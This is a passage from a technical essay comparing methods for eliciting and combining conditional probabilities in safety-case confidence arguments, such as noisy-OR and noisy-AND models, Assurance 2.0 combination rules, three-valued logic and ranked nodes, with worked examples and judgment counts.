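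Diemert and Weber estimate the total time by assuming half a minute for each decision about a step and five minutes for each decision about evidence. This gives 18 hours for the noisy models and 34 for the Dempster–Shafer rules. They chose the times by intuition and call the results rough illustrations. Half a minute seems very short for deciding how likely a system is to be fit for use if its proof is complete but its tests are inconclusive. If every decision took five minutes, the 971 decisions would take about 81 hours. Diemert and Weber quote an earlier review by Graydon and Holloway, which found no empirical evidence that such methods scale. A calculated count doesn't provide that evidence, which could only come from a trial with working engineers.

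Software can fill in default values, and if it does so for four steps out of five, the totals fall to 480 and 735. A default is still a judgment, even if no expert made it. The paper gives the default leak as 1, but the intended value is presumably 0, because a leak of 1 would make every noisy-AND claim certainly false and every noisy-OR claim certainly true, whatever the evidence.

### Assumptions, extra states and shared evidence

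An assumption attached to a claim can act as one more premise, which doubles the number of rows in the full table. Herd and colleagues' method adds only one negative conditional and an opinion on the assumption itself. A claim with two premises and three assumptions needs 32 rows in a full table but only five conditional opinions in their method, the original pair and three negative conditionals. Their method needs fewer because it doesn't require a separate judgment for each combination of failed assumptions.

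Claims with more than two possible states require far more judgments. If a claim and its n premises each have s states, the table has sⁿ rows, and each row needs s − 1 numbers. Diemert describes a method by Denney and colleagues that spreads probability over five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. With two premises, a full table would have 25 rows of four numbers, or 100 numbers, compared with four numbers for two-state claims. Diemert's own method, Certus, has nine verbal levels of belief. An expert who wrote out a result for every combination would need 9ⁿ entries, which is 81 for two premises and 59,049 for five. Diemert and Weber consider this worst case extreme, because Certus has shorthand rules such as "take the lowest belief among the premises".

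Shared evidence adds questions that a tree diagram doesn't show. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) describes a project that discovered, after issuing its safety case, that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment, across several branches of the argument.

A Bayesian network can represent this with an extra variable, "the equipment was in calibration", and an arrow from it to each affected test result. For ten results, the expert gives ten probabilities without the extra variable and 21 with it (two for each result and one for the equipment). If one person also approved all ten reports, and the expert allows for doubts about that person's competence, the count rises to 42. Hobbs and colleagues note that the list of such influences is potentially endless, since a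 flaw could also come from the equipment's supplier or from the supplier of its components.

An analyst could leave out the causes and ask directly how likely each combination of premises is. For n premises, this takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, compared with n if the premises are independent. Ten premises would therefore need 1,023 numbers instead of 10. A short questionnaire may be short only because the analyst assumed independence.

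### Counting two published arguments

The small example from Herd and colleagues, with goals G1 to G7, has six inference steps. Each step needs a pair of conditional opinions, which makes 12 opinions, and the negative conditional for assumption A1 brings the total to 13. With full tables, G1 would have three parents (G2, G3 and A1) and therefore eight rows. G2 and G3 would have four rows each, and G4, G6 and G7 would have two each, so the total would be 22.

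These totals come from counting the links in Herd and colleagues' diagram, since the paper doesn't publish them. Joining the premises replaces 22 probabilities with 13 opinions, which saves nine judgments but raises the count of free numbers from 22 to 39. For an argument this small, joining premises is therefore justified only if experts find the questions easier or if recording uncertainty separately is valuable.

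Hobbs and colleagues' example is closer to a working safety case. A train control system calculates a safe speed and applies power or brakes, and an independent monitor can stop the train. The argument has 58 claims, 42 evidence nodes and 5 strategy nodes. The strategy nodes need no probabilities, which leaves 100 nodes, with 99 links between them if the argument is a tree. The counts below follow from those figures and don't appear in the paper.

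| Method | Conditional judgments for the railway case |
|---|---|
| A pair for each link | 198 |
| Noisy-OR or noisy-AND | At most 157 (99 link strengths and 58 leaks) |
| One pair for each supported claim | At most 116 |
| Full tables | At least 198 if every claim has support |

Two of the figures are upper limits because some claims may have no support yet. The minimum for full tables applies when the 99 links are spread as evenly as possible, with one or two premises per claim. If one claim had ten premises, the minimum would rise from 198 to 1,202. The exact number depends on how many premises each claim has, which can't be worked out from the totals.

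These counts exclude the 42 ratings of the evidence and any variables for shared people and equipment. Such variables would matter here because one person approved almost all the verification reports in the example.

### Splitting a wide claim

A team can avoid very large tables by putting intermediate claims between a wide claim and its premises. Suppose the claim "all ten hazards are under control" has ten premises, one per hazard. Splitting them into two groups of five, each with its own intermediate claim, requires two tables of 32 rows and one of four, or 68 rows instead of 1,024. If the team keeps splitting until no claim has more than two premises, it needs nine tables of four rows each, or 36 rows. In general, n premises split this way need 4(n − 1) rows. Nešić and colleagues mention a method that allows at most two premises per claim, but they question whether that limit is realistic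 for safety cases.

| Method | Ten premises under one claim | Two groups of five | Two premises per claim throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 1,024 | 68 | 36 |
| A pair for each premise | 20 | 24 | 36 |
| Dempster–Shafer rules, hybrid steps | 22 | 30 | 54 |
| Noisy-OR or noisy-AND | 11 | 15 | 27 |
| One pair for the joined premises | 2 | 6 | 18 |

Adding intermediate claims reduces the number of judgments only for the full table. Every other method needs more judgments, because its count already grows slowly with the number of premises and each intermediate claim adds another step to judge.

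Splitting also loses information about how premises in different groups interact. Suppose one group covers brake hazards, the other covers power hazards, and the backup brake needs electrical power. A fault in the main brake is much more serious if the power supply can fail too, whereas a faulty brake indicator lamp is a minor problem either way. A full table has separate rows for these situations, but the top table of the split argument has a single row for "brake hazards not under control, power hazards not under control", so the expert gives one answer for both. The details of each group affect the top claim only through the intermediate claim. Premises that interact strongly therefore belong in the same group, even if a different grouping would make a neater diagram.

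A calculation that treats the groups as independent also ignores any dependence between them. For example, if the same faulty test equipment produced evidence for both groups, the two intermediate claims are likely to be wrong together.

The extra levels can also change the confidence in the top claim. Suppose all ten premises are certainly true, the expert gives 0.95 as the positive conditional at every step, and a claim is certainly false if any of its premises is false. If a single step combines all ten premises, confidence in the top claim is 0.95. If the premises are split into two groups of five, there are three steps, and confidence falls to 0.95³ = 0.86. If every claim has only two premises, there are nine steps, and confidence falls to 0.95⁹ = 0.63, although the evidence is the same. Restoring it to 0.95 would require the expert to give about 0.994 at each of the nine steps, and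 few people can reliably tell 0.994 from 0.95.

Splitting evidence into more pieces can have a similar effect. In Diemert's tests of a noisy-AND step with full link strengths and no leak, one premise at 0.9 gave the claim a confidence of 0.9, while five premises at 0.9 gave it 0.59. The drop is reasonable if the five premises are requirements that could fail independently, but misleading if someone has divided one hazard into five narrower ones and copied the old rating to each, because the system is no less safe than before.

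Joining the premises avoids the doubling, but the number of steps remains a problem. An argument with 144 claims, the average among the six published cases, would need up to 288 conditional opinions under Herd and colleagues' method, or 864 numbers if the base rates are left open. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that more complex arguments need more conditionals and that this calls for structured elicitation procedures, which they leave to future work.

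## Cutting the questions by using the logic of the argument

Sometimes the wording of an argument settles a conditional judgment. If a standard defines a safe system as one with every identified hazard under control, the probability that the system is safe when one of those hazards is out of control is zero, so no expert needs to estimate it. Several confidence models apply similar reasoning to most or all of the steps in an argument. This leaves experts far fewer conditional judgments to make, but whether it is wise to treat a step this way depends on the kind of step.

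### Treating every premise as necessary

In their worked argument with goals G1 to G7, Herd and colleagues set every negative conditional to full disbelief. If a project adopts this as a standing rule, experts give only the positive conditional for each step, so the six steps need six conditional opinions instead of twelve.

With single probabilities, the rule removes the second half of the formula for P(C) and leaves P(A) × P(C|A). The result is never too high, and it is too low by P(not A) × P(C|not A), which can't exceed P(not A), the doubt about the premise. For a premise with a probability of 0.99, the rule lowers the result by at most 0.01, whatever the expert would have answered for P(C|not A).

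The cost is larger in the worked argument. The top goal, G1, rests on G2 and G3 together. With the partial-confidence evidence, converted to single probabilities throughout, this joint premise has a probability of about 0.825. The positive conditional is 0.975, so

P(G1) = 0.825 × 0.975 + 0.175 × 0 = 0.80.

Suppose an expert thinks that G1 would still be as likely as not if the joint premise failed. Then

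P(G1) = 0.825 × 0.975 + 0.175 × 0.5 = 0.89.

(The published opinion on G1 works out at 0.85 with the rule in place. It apparently counts half of the uncertainty about the joint premise in its favour, whereas two independent claims with base rates of 0.5 would justify only a quarter.)

Answering one question cut the doubt about G1 from 0.20 to 0.11. If all six steps have a negative conditional of 0.5, the doubt falls to 0.06 (a confidence of 0.94). By that comparison, about two thirds of the original doubt came from the rule, not the evidence.

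Zero is easy to defend for G1, because the argument requires both G2 and G3, but much harder to defend for G4, which rests directly on a piece of evidence. If a test report turns out to belong to the wrong version of a component, the assessor loses a reason to think the component sound, but the discovery doesn't make it faulty. Confidence should fall back towards its level before the test. A team could therefore keep the zero where the premises define the claim, and ask an expert where the premise is evidence.

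The rule also stops being cautious when the claim is a defeater, because having too little confidence in a doubt means having too much confidence in whatever it would undermine.

### Asking only about the case where every premise holds

Nešić and colleagues go further and drop the false-premise cases from the calculation. They start from a claim C, premises A₁ to Aₙ and an inference rule R, such as "a hazard is under control if its probability is below the limit". Each premise may be true or false, and the rule may be sound or unsound, so the law of total probability splits P(C) into 2ⁿ⁺¹ cases. They keep the one in which everything holds:

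P(C) ≥ P(C | R, A₁, …, Aₙ) × P(R) × P(A₁) × … × P(Aₙ).

The first factor on the right represents whether the premises are the ones the rule requires. It is 1 if they match and should be close to zero if evidence is missing or contrary. Nešić and colleagues use 0.1 in their examples. The expert then mainly has to estimate P(R), though its value is sometimes already known. P(R) is 1 if someone can prove that the rule follows from agreed definitions, or if the relevant safety standard prescribes it. For rules that lead from evidence to a claim, Nešić and colleagues suggest taking values from published studies of how well reviews, tests and static analysis find faults.

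The calculation runs in an ordinary Bayesian network. The table for each claim still has all its rows, but nobody has to fill them in, because the row where everything holds contains a 1 and every other row contains a 0.

Their example is a fragment of a safety case with two hazards. A review supports the claim that the hazard list is complete, tests support the claim that one hazard is gone, and formal verification supports the claim that the other is rare enough. The three rules get values of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Four further claims, about the tools and the competence of the staff, get 0.99 each. Everything else is 1, so confidence in the top claim is at least

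0.9 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99⁴ = 0.81.

The four further claims are needed because Nešić and colleagues require every step from evidence to come with a claim about whoever or whatever produced that evidence. These extra premises partly offset the reduction in conditionals. That seems a good trade, since "is this tool qualified?" is easier to answer than "how likely is the claim if the test result is wrong?"

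Nešić and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out false-premise cases, besides the difficulty of judging them. First, these cases contribute very little, since a claim is unlikely to be true when a premise or the rule has failed. Second, if a claim can be true without one of its premises, the argument has more premises than it needs, which they regard as the known fallacy of the irrelevant premise.

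Both reasons hold for the step that combines the hazards. The example defines safety as mitigating every identified hazard, so a system with an unmitigated hazard is unsafe by definition and the omitted cases contribute nothing.

These shortcuts don't work for redundant designs. Take a train control system with an independent monitor, like the one described earlier. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the controller is reliable enough with probability 0.9 and the monitor with probability 0.95. Both premises are relevant, but neither is necessary, because either system can keep the train safe on its own. If their failures are independent, the train is safe with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.995. The lower bound is 0.855 because it counts only the case in which both work.

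In this example, the engineers can judge the false-premise case, because they built the monitor for a failed controller and can inject faults on a test track and watch what happens. A team that knows how many faulty components its test suite lets through can calculate the negative conditional with Bayes' rule. The false-premise case is hardest to judge for one-off claims with no failure data and no designed fallback.

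The bound also falls as the argument grows. When Nešić and colleagues add 18 hazards to the fragment, confidence in the top claim drops from 0.81 to 0.56. (If each new hazard brought its own factor of 0.95, as the description suggests, the result would be about 0.32. The published figure corresponds to about 0.98 per hazard.) They defend the drop by arguing that a system with 20 imperfectly controlled hazards can't deserve the same confidence as a system with two. That is reasonable if the hazards are really separate, but it means that no single pass mark can serve both large and small cases. Nešić and colleagues propose deriving a baseline from the safety case of a system already known to be safe, then adjusting it for each company and project. They leave the details to future work, so setting the pass mark still requires a difficult judgment.

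Finally, the formula multiplies the premises as if they were independent given the evidence. Nešić and colleagues justify this by noting that most published arguments treat premises that way and that the common notations don't show dependence. This is weak support, because premises can depend on each other even if the diagram doesn't show it. If they tend to be true together, the product is too low but is still a valid lower bound. If one tends to fail when the other succeeds, the product can be too high. For example, in a vehicle with a strict weight limit, heavier fire protection leaves less weight for crash protection. If each premise has a probability of 0.7, the product is 0.49, but the probability that both are true could be as low as 0.40.

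### Moving the doubt into the claims

Assurance 2.0 avoids conditional questions by requiring every reasoning step above the evidence to be deductive, so that the premises and the sideclaim together guarantee the claim (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*). If the premises only "strongly suggest" the claim, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the step is either fallacious or missing a premise. The positive conditional is then 1 by construction. Any doubt the expert had about the step becomes doubt about the sideclaim, which might be "the list of hazards is complete and covers hazards that occur together". The expert judges the sideclaim like any other statement about the project, without having to suppose anything.

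Reviewers have to check the logic and deal with the defeaters before anyone calculates a number. After that, the earlier versions of the method offered two rules for combining confidence. The product rule multiplies the confidence in all the premises and the sideclaim:

conf(C) = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ.

The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts, where the doubt about a claim is one minus the confidence in it:

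conf(C) ≥ 1 − [(1 − c₁) + (1 − c₂) + … + (1 − cₙ)].

For three premises with confidence 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the product is 0.612, and the sum-of-doubts rule gives 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) = 0.55. If the doubts add up to more than 1, the rule gives zero.

The second figure is a Fréchet bound, the lowest probability that all three premises can have together, given only their separate probabilities. The upper bound is the smallest of the three probabilities, 0.80, so the answer lies between 0.55 and 0.80 however the premises depend on each other. The sum-of-doubts rule therefore holds with or without independence, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* is mistaken in stating that the rule assumes it. If the doubts overlap, adding them counts the overlap more than once, which only makes the result more cautious. The lower bound is exact when no two of the doubts can be true together.

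The same paper applies both rules to part of a safety case about cyber misuse of an AI system. The claim is that the operators can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. Its three premises are that monitoring detects such attacks within one day, that staff revise the safety case within five days of detection, and that the system goes offline within one day of the top claim becoming false. Each premise needs one judgment about its evidence and one about a sideclaim, and the step that combines the premises has its own sideclaim, for a total of seven components. With illustrative values between 0.6 and 0.9, the product rule gives 0.17 and the sum-of-doubts rule gives zero.

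The paper then works backwards from a target of 95% confidence. If all seven components have the same confidence p, the product rule requires p⁷ = 0.95 and the sum-of-doubts rule requires 7p − 6 = 0.95. Both give a p of about 99.3%. According to the paper, confidence this high would probably be extremely hard to achieve for any of these claims, which are a small part of one argument. The published cases that Diemert and Weber collected have an average of 110 evidence items. With that many components, the product rule would require about 99.95% confidence in each.

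The two rules give nearly the same result at this level because small doubts rarely overlap by chance. Neither covers doubts that have a common cause. If seven components at 99.3% all held or failed together, confidence in the claim would be 99.3% instead of 95%.

### A formula for each kind of support

In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. They object that both rules give very low confidence at the top of any sizeable argument and take almost no account of how the argument works. Logic requires every premise to be true, whether the premises cover different hazards or support the same point in different ways, but this difference matters a great deal for confidence.

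The new method still assesses evidence with a single conditional, the probability of the useful claim given the measured claim. Bloomfield and Rushby normally give the measured claim a probability of 1, so the negative conditional has no effect. They multiply the result by confidence in the sideclaim. For the earlier sideclaim about measuring coverage on the code that runs, that confidence is either 1 or 0.

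A step with one premise works similarly. In the paper's example, confidence in the premise is 0.8, confidence in the sideclaim is 0.9, and the expert gives the inference itself a factor of 0.95. Confidence in the claim is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684. The full-disbelief rule still applies, because this product adds no confidence for cases in which the premise or the sideclaim is false.

When a claim rests on several premises, which they call subclaims, Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much of the doubt about the claim each premise removes. They picture the doubt as a set of scenarios in which the claim is false. Each premise rules out some of these scenarios, and the right formula depends on how the sets ruled out by different premises overlap.

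**Diverse premises** support the same claim in different ways. Suppose testing gives 0.95 confidence that a program has no unreachable code and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 0.90. If the two methods miss problems independently, the remaining doubt is the product of the separate doubts:

conf(C) = 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.995.

The expert has to judge a new sideclaim, that the methods are diverse enough. If confidence in this is 0.9, overall confidence becomes 0.995 × 0.9 = 0.8955. Testing alone gave 0.95, so adding good evidence has lowered confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby take the result to show only that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low.

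The anomaly arises because the negative conditional is missing, that is, the probability that the claim is true if the methods are not diverse. In that case the static analysis may add nothing, but the test results still support the claim. If the expert answers this one extra question with 0.95, the overall probability becomes 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.99, which removes the anomaly.

**Partitioned premises** each deal with a separate part of the problem. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the parts are hazard 1 alone, hazard 2 alone, and everything else, including both hazards at once. The expert judges that these parts carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence within them is 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80. Confidence in the claim is the weighted average:

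conf(C) = 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.905.

With 0.99 confidence in the sideclaim that the parts cover everything without overlapping, the result is 0.896. The new judgments are the weights, and n premises require choosing only n − 1 of them because they must add up to 1.

The average is correct when the parts are alternative circumstances and the system will face one of them. It isn't correct for the claim that the engineers have controlled every hazard, because that claim can't be more probable than its least probable premise. That limit would be 0.80 here, but the average is above 0.90. The difference grows with the number of premises. Twenty premises at 0.95 have an average of 0.95, but if they are independent, the probability that all of them are true is only 0.36. Experts therefore need to know exactly what the claim means before they supply weights for it.

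**Contained premises** are those where one rules out everything the other does. If a full test campaign gives 0.95 and a selection of the same tests gives 0.80, confidence in the claim is the larger figure, 0.95. The team must also judge whether one premise really covers the other. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for such arguments on their own. But taking the larger figure also gives the Fréchet lower bound for diverse premises, so a team that can't show independence can use it without asking any further questions.

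**Cumulative premises** build on one another in sequence, and the claim needs all of them. The cyberattack argument is an example, because staff can revise the safety case only after someone has detected the attack. The formula is the chain rule of probability:

conf(C) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂).

Ignoring the sideclaim for the combined step, the three premises have confidence 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56, which gives 0.22. The product rule gives the same result, but Bloomfield and Rushby regard it as exact here because the later premises already contain the condition ("within five days of detection").

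That holds only if the experts gave each number on the supposition that the earlier premises were true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that detection, revision and shutdown may all depend on one team and one budget. If they do, an expert who learns that detection succeeded should become more confident in revision and shutdown, and a figure given without that knowledge would be too low. The experts therefore have to judge conditional probabilities, but only one for each premise after the first, always supposing that the earlier premises are true.

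The next table applies each formula to the same three premises, with confidence 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, before any factor for the sideclaim.

| Formula | Confidence in the claim | Extra judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 0.55 | None |
| Product | 0.612 | Whether the premises are independent |
| Cumulative | 0.761 | Two conditionals, here 0.89 and 0.95 |
| Partitioned | 0.865 | The weights, here 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 |
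| Contained | 0.90 | Whether the strongest premise covers the others |
| Diverse | 0.997 | Whether the doubts are independent |

The number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of premises. But the doubt about the claim ranges from 0.003 to 0.45, a factor of 150, depending on which formula someone picks. The choice of formula deserves at least as much scrutiny as any of the three numbers, and a reviewer should be able to see who made it and why.

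### When the premises depend on one another

Each of these formulas relies on an assumption about dependence, which matters most when confidence is low. For two diverse premises, each held with confidence 0.49, the formula gives 0.74. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.49, if they rule out exactly the same problems, to 0.98, if they rule out entirely different ones. For premises at 0.95 and 0.90, the range is only 0.95 to 1. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest calculating the extremes and looking further into the dependence only if it makes a significant difference.

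If it does, one way to examine the dependence is to ask how surprising the second piece of evidence would be. In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby show that the second item, E₂, multiplies the confidence left by the first, E₁, by

P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

The ratio is large when E₂ is likely if the claim is true but unlikely given E₁ alone. Suppose (the figures are invented) that tests have raised confidence in a component to 0.95, and that a correct component will pass any further check. A second batch of similar tests would also pass 80% of the faulty components that passed the first batch. The chance of a pass is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.99, so a pass raises confidence to 0.95 / 0.99 = 0.96. If the second check were instead a static analysis that would pass only 30% of those faulty components, a pass would raise confidence to 0.95 / 0.965 = 0.98. The expert need only supply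 one new number, the share of the remaining faulty components that the second check would miss.

When the dependence is more complicated, the step concerned needs its own small Bayesian network. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a specification from which engineers derive both the software and the test oracle, the mechanism that decides whether a test result is correct. A mistake in the specification can therefore cause errors in both. Using invented figures, they give the specification a 0.99 probability of being correct. If it is correct, the software is correct with probability 0.99 and the oracle with probability 0.95. These probabilities fall to 0.5 and 0.02 if the specification is wrong. Faulty software passes 5% of the time with a correct oracle and 30% of the time with a faulty one.

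From these inputs, faulty software passes its tests about 14% of the time. If the state of the oracle had nothing to do with the state of the software, the figure would be about 6%. The shared specification more than doubles the chance of a false pass, because software that is faulty is more likely to have come from a bad specification, and so is its oracle. (Bloomfield and Rushby report 33%, which can't be right for these inputs, since the figure has to lie between 5% and 30%.)

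The network needs nine probabilities, including two for how often correct software passes. A person must also draw it, because the safety argument doesn't contain the arrow from the specification to the oracle. Bloomfield and Rushby call drawing the network a creative act that can't be automated, and they use such networks only for the few steps whose premises have complex dependencies.

### True, false or uncertain

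Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, label each claim at the bottom of the argument true, false or uncertain instead of using numbers. They object that once a number enters a calculation, any record of the knowledge behind it is lost.

A claim counts as true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong. The evidence must point consistently in one direction after an active search for counterevidence, and its interpretation must be uncontroversial. The source must be trustworthy and the method sound. If the knowledge is weaker, a team can still treat the claim as an assumption if the team can either enforce it or detect when it stops being true and respond. Otherwise the claim is uncertain.

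Ordinary logic then determines the values of the higher claims, so the experts don't answer any conditional questions. A claim that needs all its premises is true if they are all true, false if any is false, and uncertain otherwise. Under a new rule for sideclaims, the claim takes the value its premises give it if the sideclaim is true, and is uncertain if the sideclaim is false or uncertain, whatever the premises are.

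The three-valued rule for sideclaims is more sensible than multiplication in one respect. If the reason for a step fails, Bloomfield and Rushby's formula gives the claim zero confidence, as though someone had refuted it. Under the three-valued rule, the argument no longer shows whether the claim is true.

Hafver and colleagues apply the method to a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. The top claim is that the tool finds cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure up close. There is strong evidence that it matches experts who look at the same photographs. But experts might find more cracks in person than in photographs, and until that is settled, both the comparison and the top claim remain uncertain. The team now knows what to investigate, which they might not have learned from a figure such as 0.7.

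This method loses a good deal of information in exchange. Claims with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.94 can both come out as uncertain, as can arguments with one open doubt and with thirty. Hafver and colleagues tolerate this loss because they think nobody should accept an argument with any remaining uncertainty. That standard is severe for low-risk equipment. One of Bloomfield and Rushby's main reasons for using numbers is to decide how much the evidence can be reduced when less is at stake.

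The method also ignores small doubts. If twenty necessary premises each pass the test for strong knowledge, the method treats the claim they support as true, along with everything built on it in the same way. But if each premise still has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the claim has only a 36% chance of being true. The method is therefore stricter than the numerical methods about a single open question, but more lenient about many small doubts. Hafver and colleagues also state that any uncertain claim makes the top claim uncertain, but this doesn't follow from their logic when a claim has alternative supports, because one true premise is then enough even if the other is uncertain.

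They do mention a numerical version of their sideclaim rule. With A for the combined premises and B for the sideclaim, it is

P(C) = P(A) × P(B) + 0.5 × (1 − P(B)).

They warn against using the formula, because the result would look more precise than the knowledge behind it. It is still a useful check on the testing and static analysis example, where the combined premises had a probability of 0.995 and the sideclaim about diversity had 0.9. The formula gives 0.95, compared with 0.90 under Bloomfield and Rushby's multiplication and 0.99 when the expert remembers that the test results still stand. The three calculations differ only in the probability they give the claim if the sideclaim is false, which is 0.5, 0 and 0.95 respectively.

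## Filling a whole table from a few answers

The rows of a conditional probability table usually follow a pattern. If an expert can describe the pattern in a few numbers, a formula can compute the remaining rows. Each formula can reproduce only certain patterns, so a poorly chosen formula produces wrong figures in rows that no expert has looked at.

### Noisy-OR

Noisy-OR suits a claim that any one of several premises could establish by itself, though perhaps not with certainty. Each premise has a link strength v, the probability that it establishes the claim if it is true. The leak k is the probability that something outside the list establishes the claim. For any row of the table,

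P(C | row) = 1 − (1 − k) × the product of (1 − vᵢ) over the premises that are true in that row.

The claim fails only if the leak and every true premise fail to establish it, so the formula multiplies the probabilities of those failures. Hobbs and colleagues use a version that also takes in x, the confidence in each premise:

P(C) = 1 − (1 − k) × (1 − x₁v₁) × … × (1 − xₙvₙ).

In their example, two pieces of evidence support the claim that a complex algorithm is correct. They are 90% confident that engineers ran and recorded the dynamic tests properly, but they give the tests a link strength of only 0.17, because no finite amount of testing is likely to cover every state of the algorithm. The other piece of evidence is a formal proof. Nobody has checked it yet, so confidence in it is 50%, but a correct proof would settle the matter, which means a link strength of 1.0. With no leak,

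P(C) = 1 − (1 − 0.90 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.50 × 1.0) = 1 − 0.847 × 0.50 = 0.58.

Removing all doubt about the test records would raise confidence in the algorithm only from 0.58 to 0.585. A review that raised confidence in the proof to 0.80 would raise confidence in the algorithm to 0.83, and Hobbs and colleagues likewise conclude that the team should work on the proof. Adding a leak of 0.1, to account for other reasons to think the algorithm correct, would raise the original 0.58 to 0.62.

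The formula for a row assumes that the premises establish the claim independently. For example, whether the tests would have exposed a fault must have nothing to do with whether the proof rules that fault out. The version with x also assumes that the premises are independent, so that a badly kept test record, for instance, doesn't make a faulty proof more likely. A Bayesian network can relax this second assumption with extra arrows between the premises, but every row still depends on the first. In the test-and-proof example, dependence between the premises hardly matters, because the answer lies between 0.57 and 0.585 however they are related.

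Noisy-OR can't represent premises that are weak separately but strong together. It also only lets a true premise raise the claim's probability, so a defeater, which counts against the claim, needs a separate step.

### Asking for a link strength

To give a link strength, the expert has to estimate the probability of the claim, supposing that one premise is true and all the others are false. The question "How strongly does this premise support the claim?" is too vague to elicit that estimate. The University of Washington's teaching slides *NOISY-OR* use the example of an alarm that either a burglary or an earthquake can set off. The strength for burglary is the probability of an alarm if there is a burglary and no earthquake.

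Supposing that the other premises are false differs from ignoring them. To give a strength for the tests, the expert has to imagine that the proof is wrong, and a wrong proof may be a sign that something is wrong with the algorithm. The answer could be higher if the expert only imagines that nobody has attempted a proof. Hobbs and colleagues describe the tests "on their own" and the proof as if "no other evidence were available", which is closer to ignoring the other premises than to supposing they are false.

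The leak causes another problem. Take the fit-for-use claim from earlier, where the expert gave the claim a probability of 0.30 if the tests are inconclusive and the verification is missing, 0.85 if only the tests are conclusive, and 0.80 if only the verification is done. The leak is 0.30. But 0.85 isn't the link strength of the tests, because it already includes the chance that the claim is true for other reasons. Someone who enters it as a strength gets 1 − 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.895 for a row that should be 0.85. The correct strength is

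v = (0.85 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.79,

and the same conversion gives the verification 0.71. The row with both premises true then comes to 0.96, close to the 0.98 that the expert gave when asked directly.

An analyst can avoid the conversion by asking for the strength directly: "Leaving aside every other reason why the system might be fit for use, how likely is it that conclusive tests would establish it?" Both forms of the question are in use, and *Canonical Models*, a set of lecture slides, treats them as two parametrizations of the same model. Errors arise when the expert answers one form but the software uses the other.

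### Noisy-AND

A noisy-AND suits a claim that needs all its premises. It is a noisy-OR with true and false swapped throughout, so the formula multiplies over the premises that fail:

P(C | row) = (1 − k) × the product of (1 − vᵢ) over the premises that are false in that row.

The link strength now measures the damage that a failed premise does. A premise with a strength of 1 is indispensable, and one with a strength of 0 is irrelevant. The leak is the doubt that remains when every premise is true. With confidence in the premises included, the formula becomes

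P(C) = (1 − k) × [1 − (1 − x₁)v₁] × … × [1 − (1 − xₙ)vₙ].

Hobbs and colleagues apply it to the claim that a system's hazards are adequately mitigated, which requires that the team has identified all the hazards and mitigated each one. They set the leak at 0.1. To take invented figures, if confidence in the two premises is 0.9 and 0.8 and both are indispensable, confidence in the claim is (1 − 0.1) × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.65. With this leak, it can't exceed 0.9 whatever the confidence in the premises.

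To find a premise's strength, the analyst asks how likely the claim is if that premise is false and all the others are true, divides the answer by 1 − k, and subtracts the result from 1. Experts may find this question easier than the noisy-OR one because they are familiar with nearly complete cases that have one thing wrong. The formula assumes that each false premise lowers the claim's probability independently of the others, so it can't represent a backup, where losing one of two premises lowers the probability only slightly but losing both lowers it drastically.

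### Ranked nodes

Many factors behind a safety claim, such as the quality of a team's testing, come in degrees. Fenton, Neil and Caballero (2007), in *Using Ranked Nodes to Model Qualitative Judgments in Bayesian Networks*, developed a method for variables with ordered states, for example from "very low" to "very high". The software places the states on a hidden scale from 0 to 1. With five states, "very low" covers 0 to 0.2, "low" covers 0.2 to 0.4, and so on. A true-or-false claim would split the scale in half.

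The expert chooses a rule for combining the parents, gives each parent a weight, and gives a variance that expresses how loosely the child follows the rule. The simplest rule is a weighted average:

μ = (w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

The software centres a normal curve on μ, cuts it off at 0 and 1, and rescales the rest to an area of 1. The area under the curve over each interval is the probability of that state. For example, if μ is 0.5 and the variance is 0.01, the middle state gets 68% and its two neighbours get about 16% each.

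An average lets a strong factor make up for a weak one. In one commercial project, an expert told Fenton and colleagues that effective testing needs both good people and enough effort, although very good people can compensate a little for a lack of effort. This calls for a weighted minimum. The software calculates

(wᵢXᵢ + the sum of the other X values) / (wᵢ + n − 1)

for each parent and uses the smallest result. If every weight is 1, this is the plain average, and with very large weights it approaches the lowest of the parents' values. A weighted maximum works the same way for factors that can substitute for one another.

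Fenton and colleagues gave staff quality a weight of 3 and effort a weight of 1. With each state placed at the middle of its interval, very poor staff making a very great effort score 0.3, which is "low", and very good staff making hardly any effort score 0.5, the middle state. The expert had described these two cases as close to "very low" and "low". The results are in the right order, but both are one state too high, and lowering them would take larger weights. Calculating a few example rows and showing them to the expert would catch this kind of mismatch.

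Ranked nodes always produce distributions with a single peak, and the variance is the same in every row. An expert therefore can't specify that the outcome is less certain when factors conflict than when they agree. If a factor's effect doesn't run in one direction, the analyst has to recode the factor first. Fenton and colleagues give the example of workload, where too much and too little can both damage concentration.

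### Weighted sums

Das (2004), in *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, starts from the problem that some rows of a table make no sense to the expert. His example is a small company whose efficiency depends on staff morale, staff training and managerial expertise. An expert would struggle to think of a company with very high morale, very poor training and very incompetent managers, and would have to revise long-held assumptions before imagining how it might perform.

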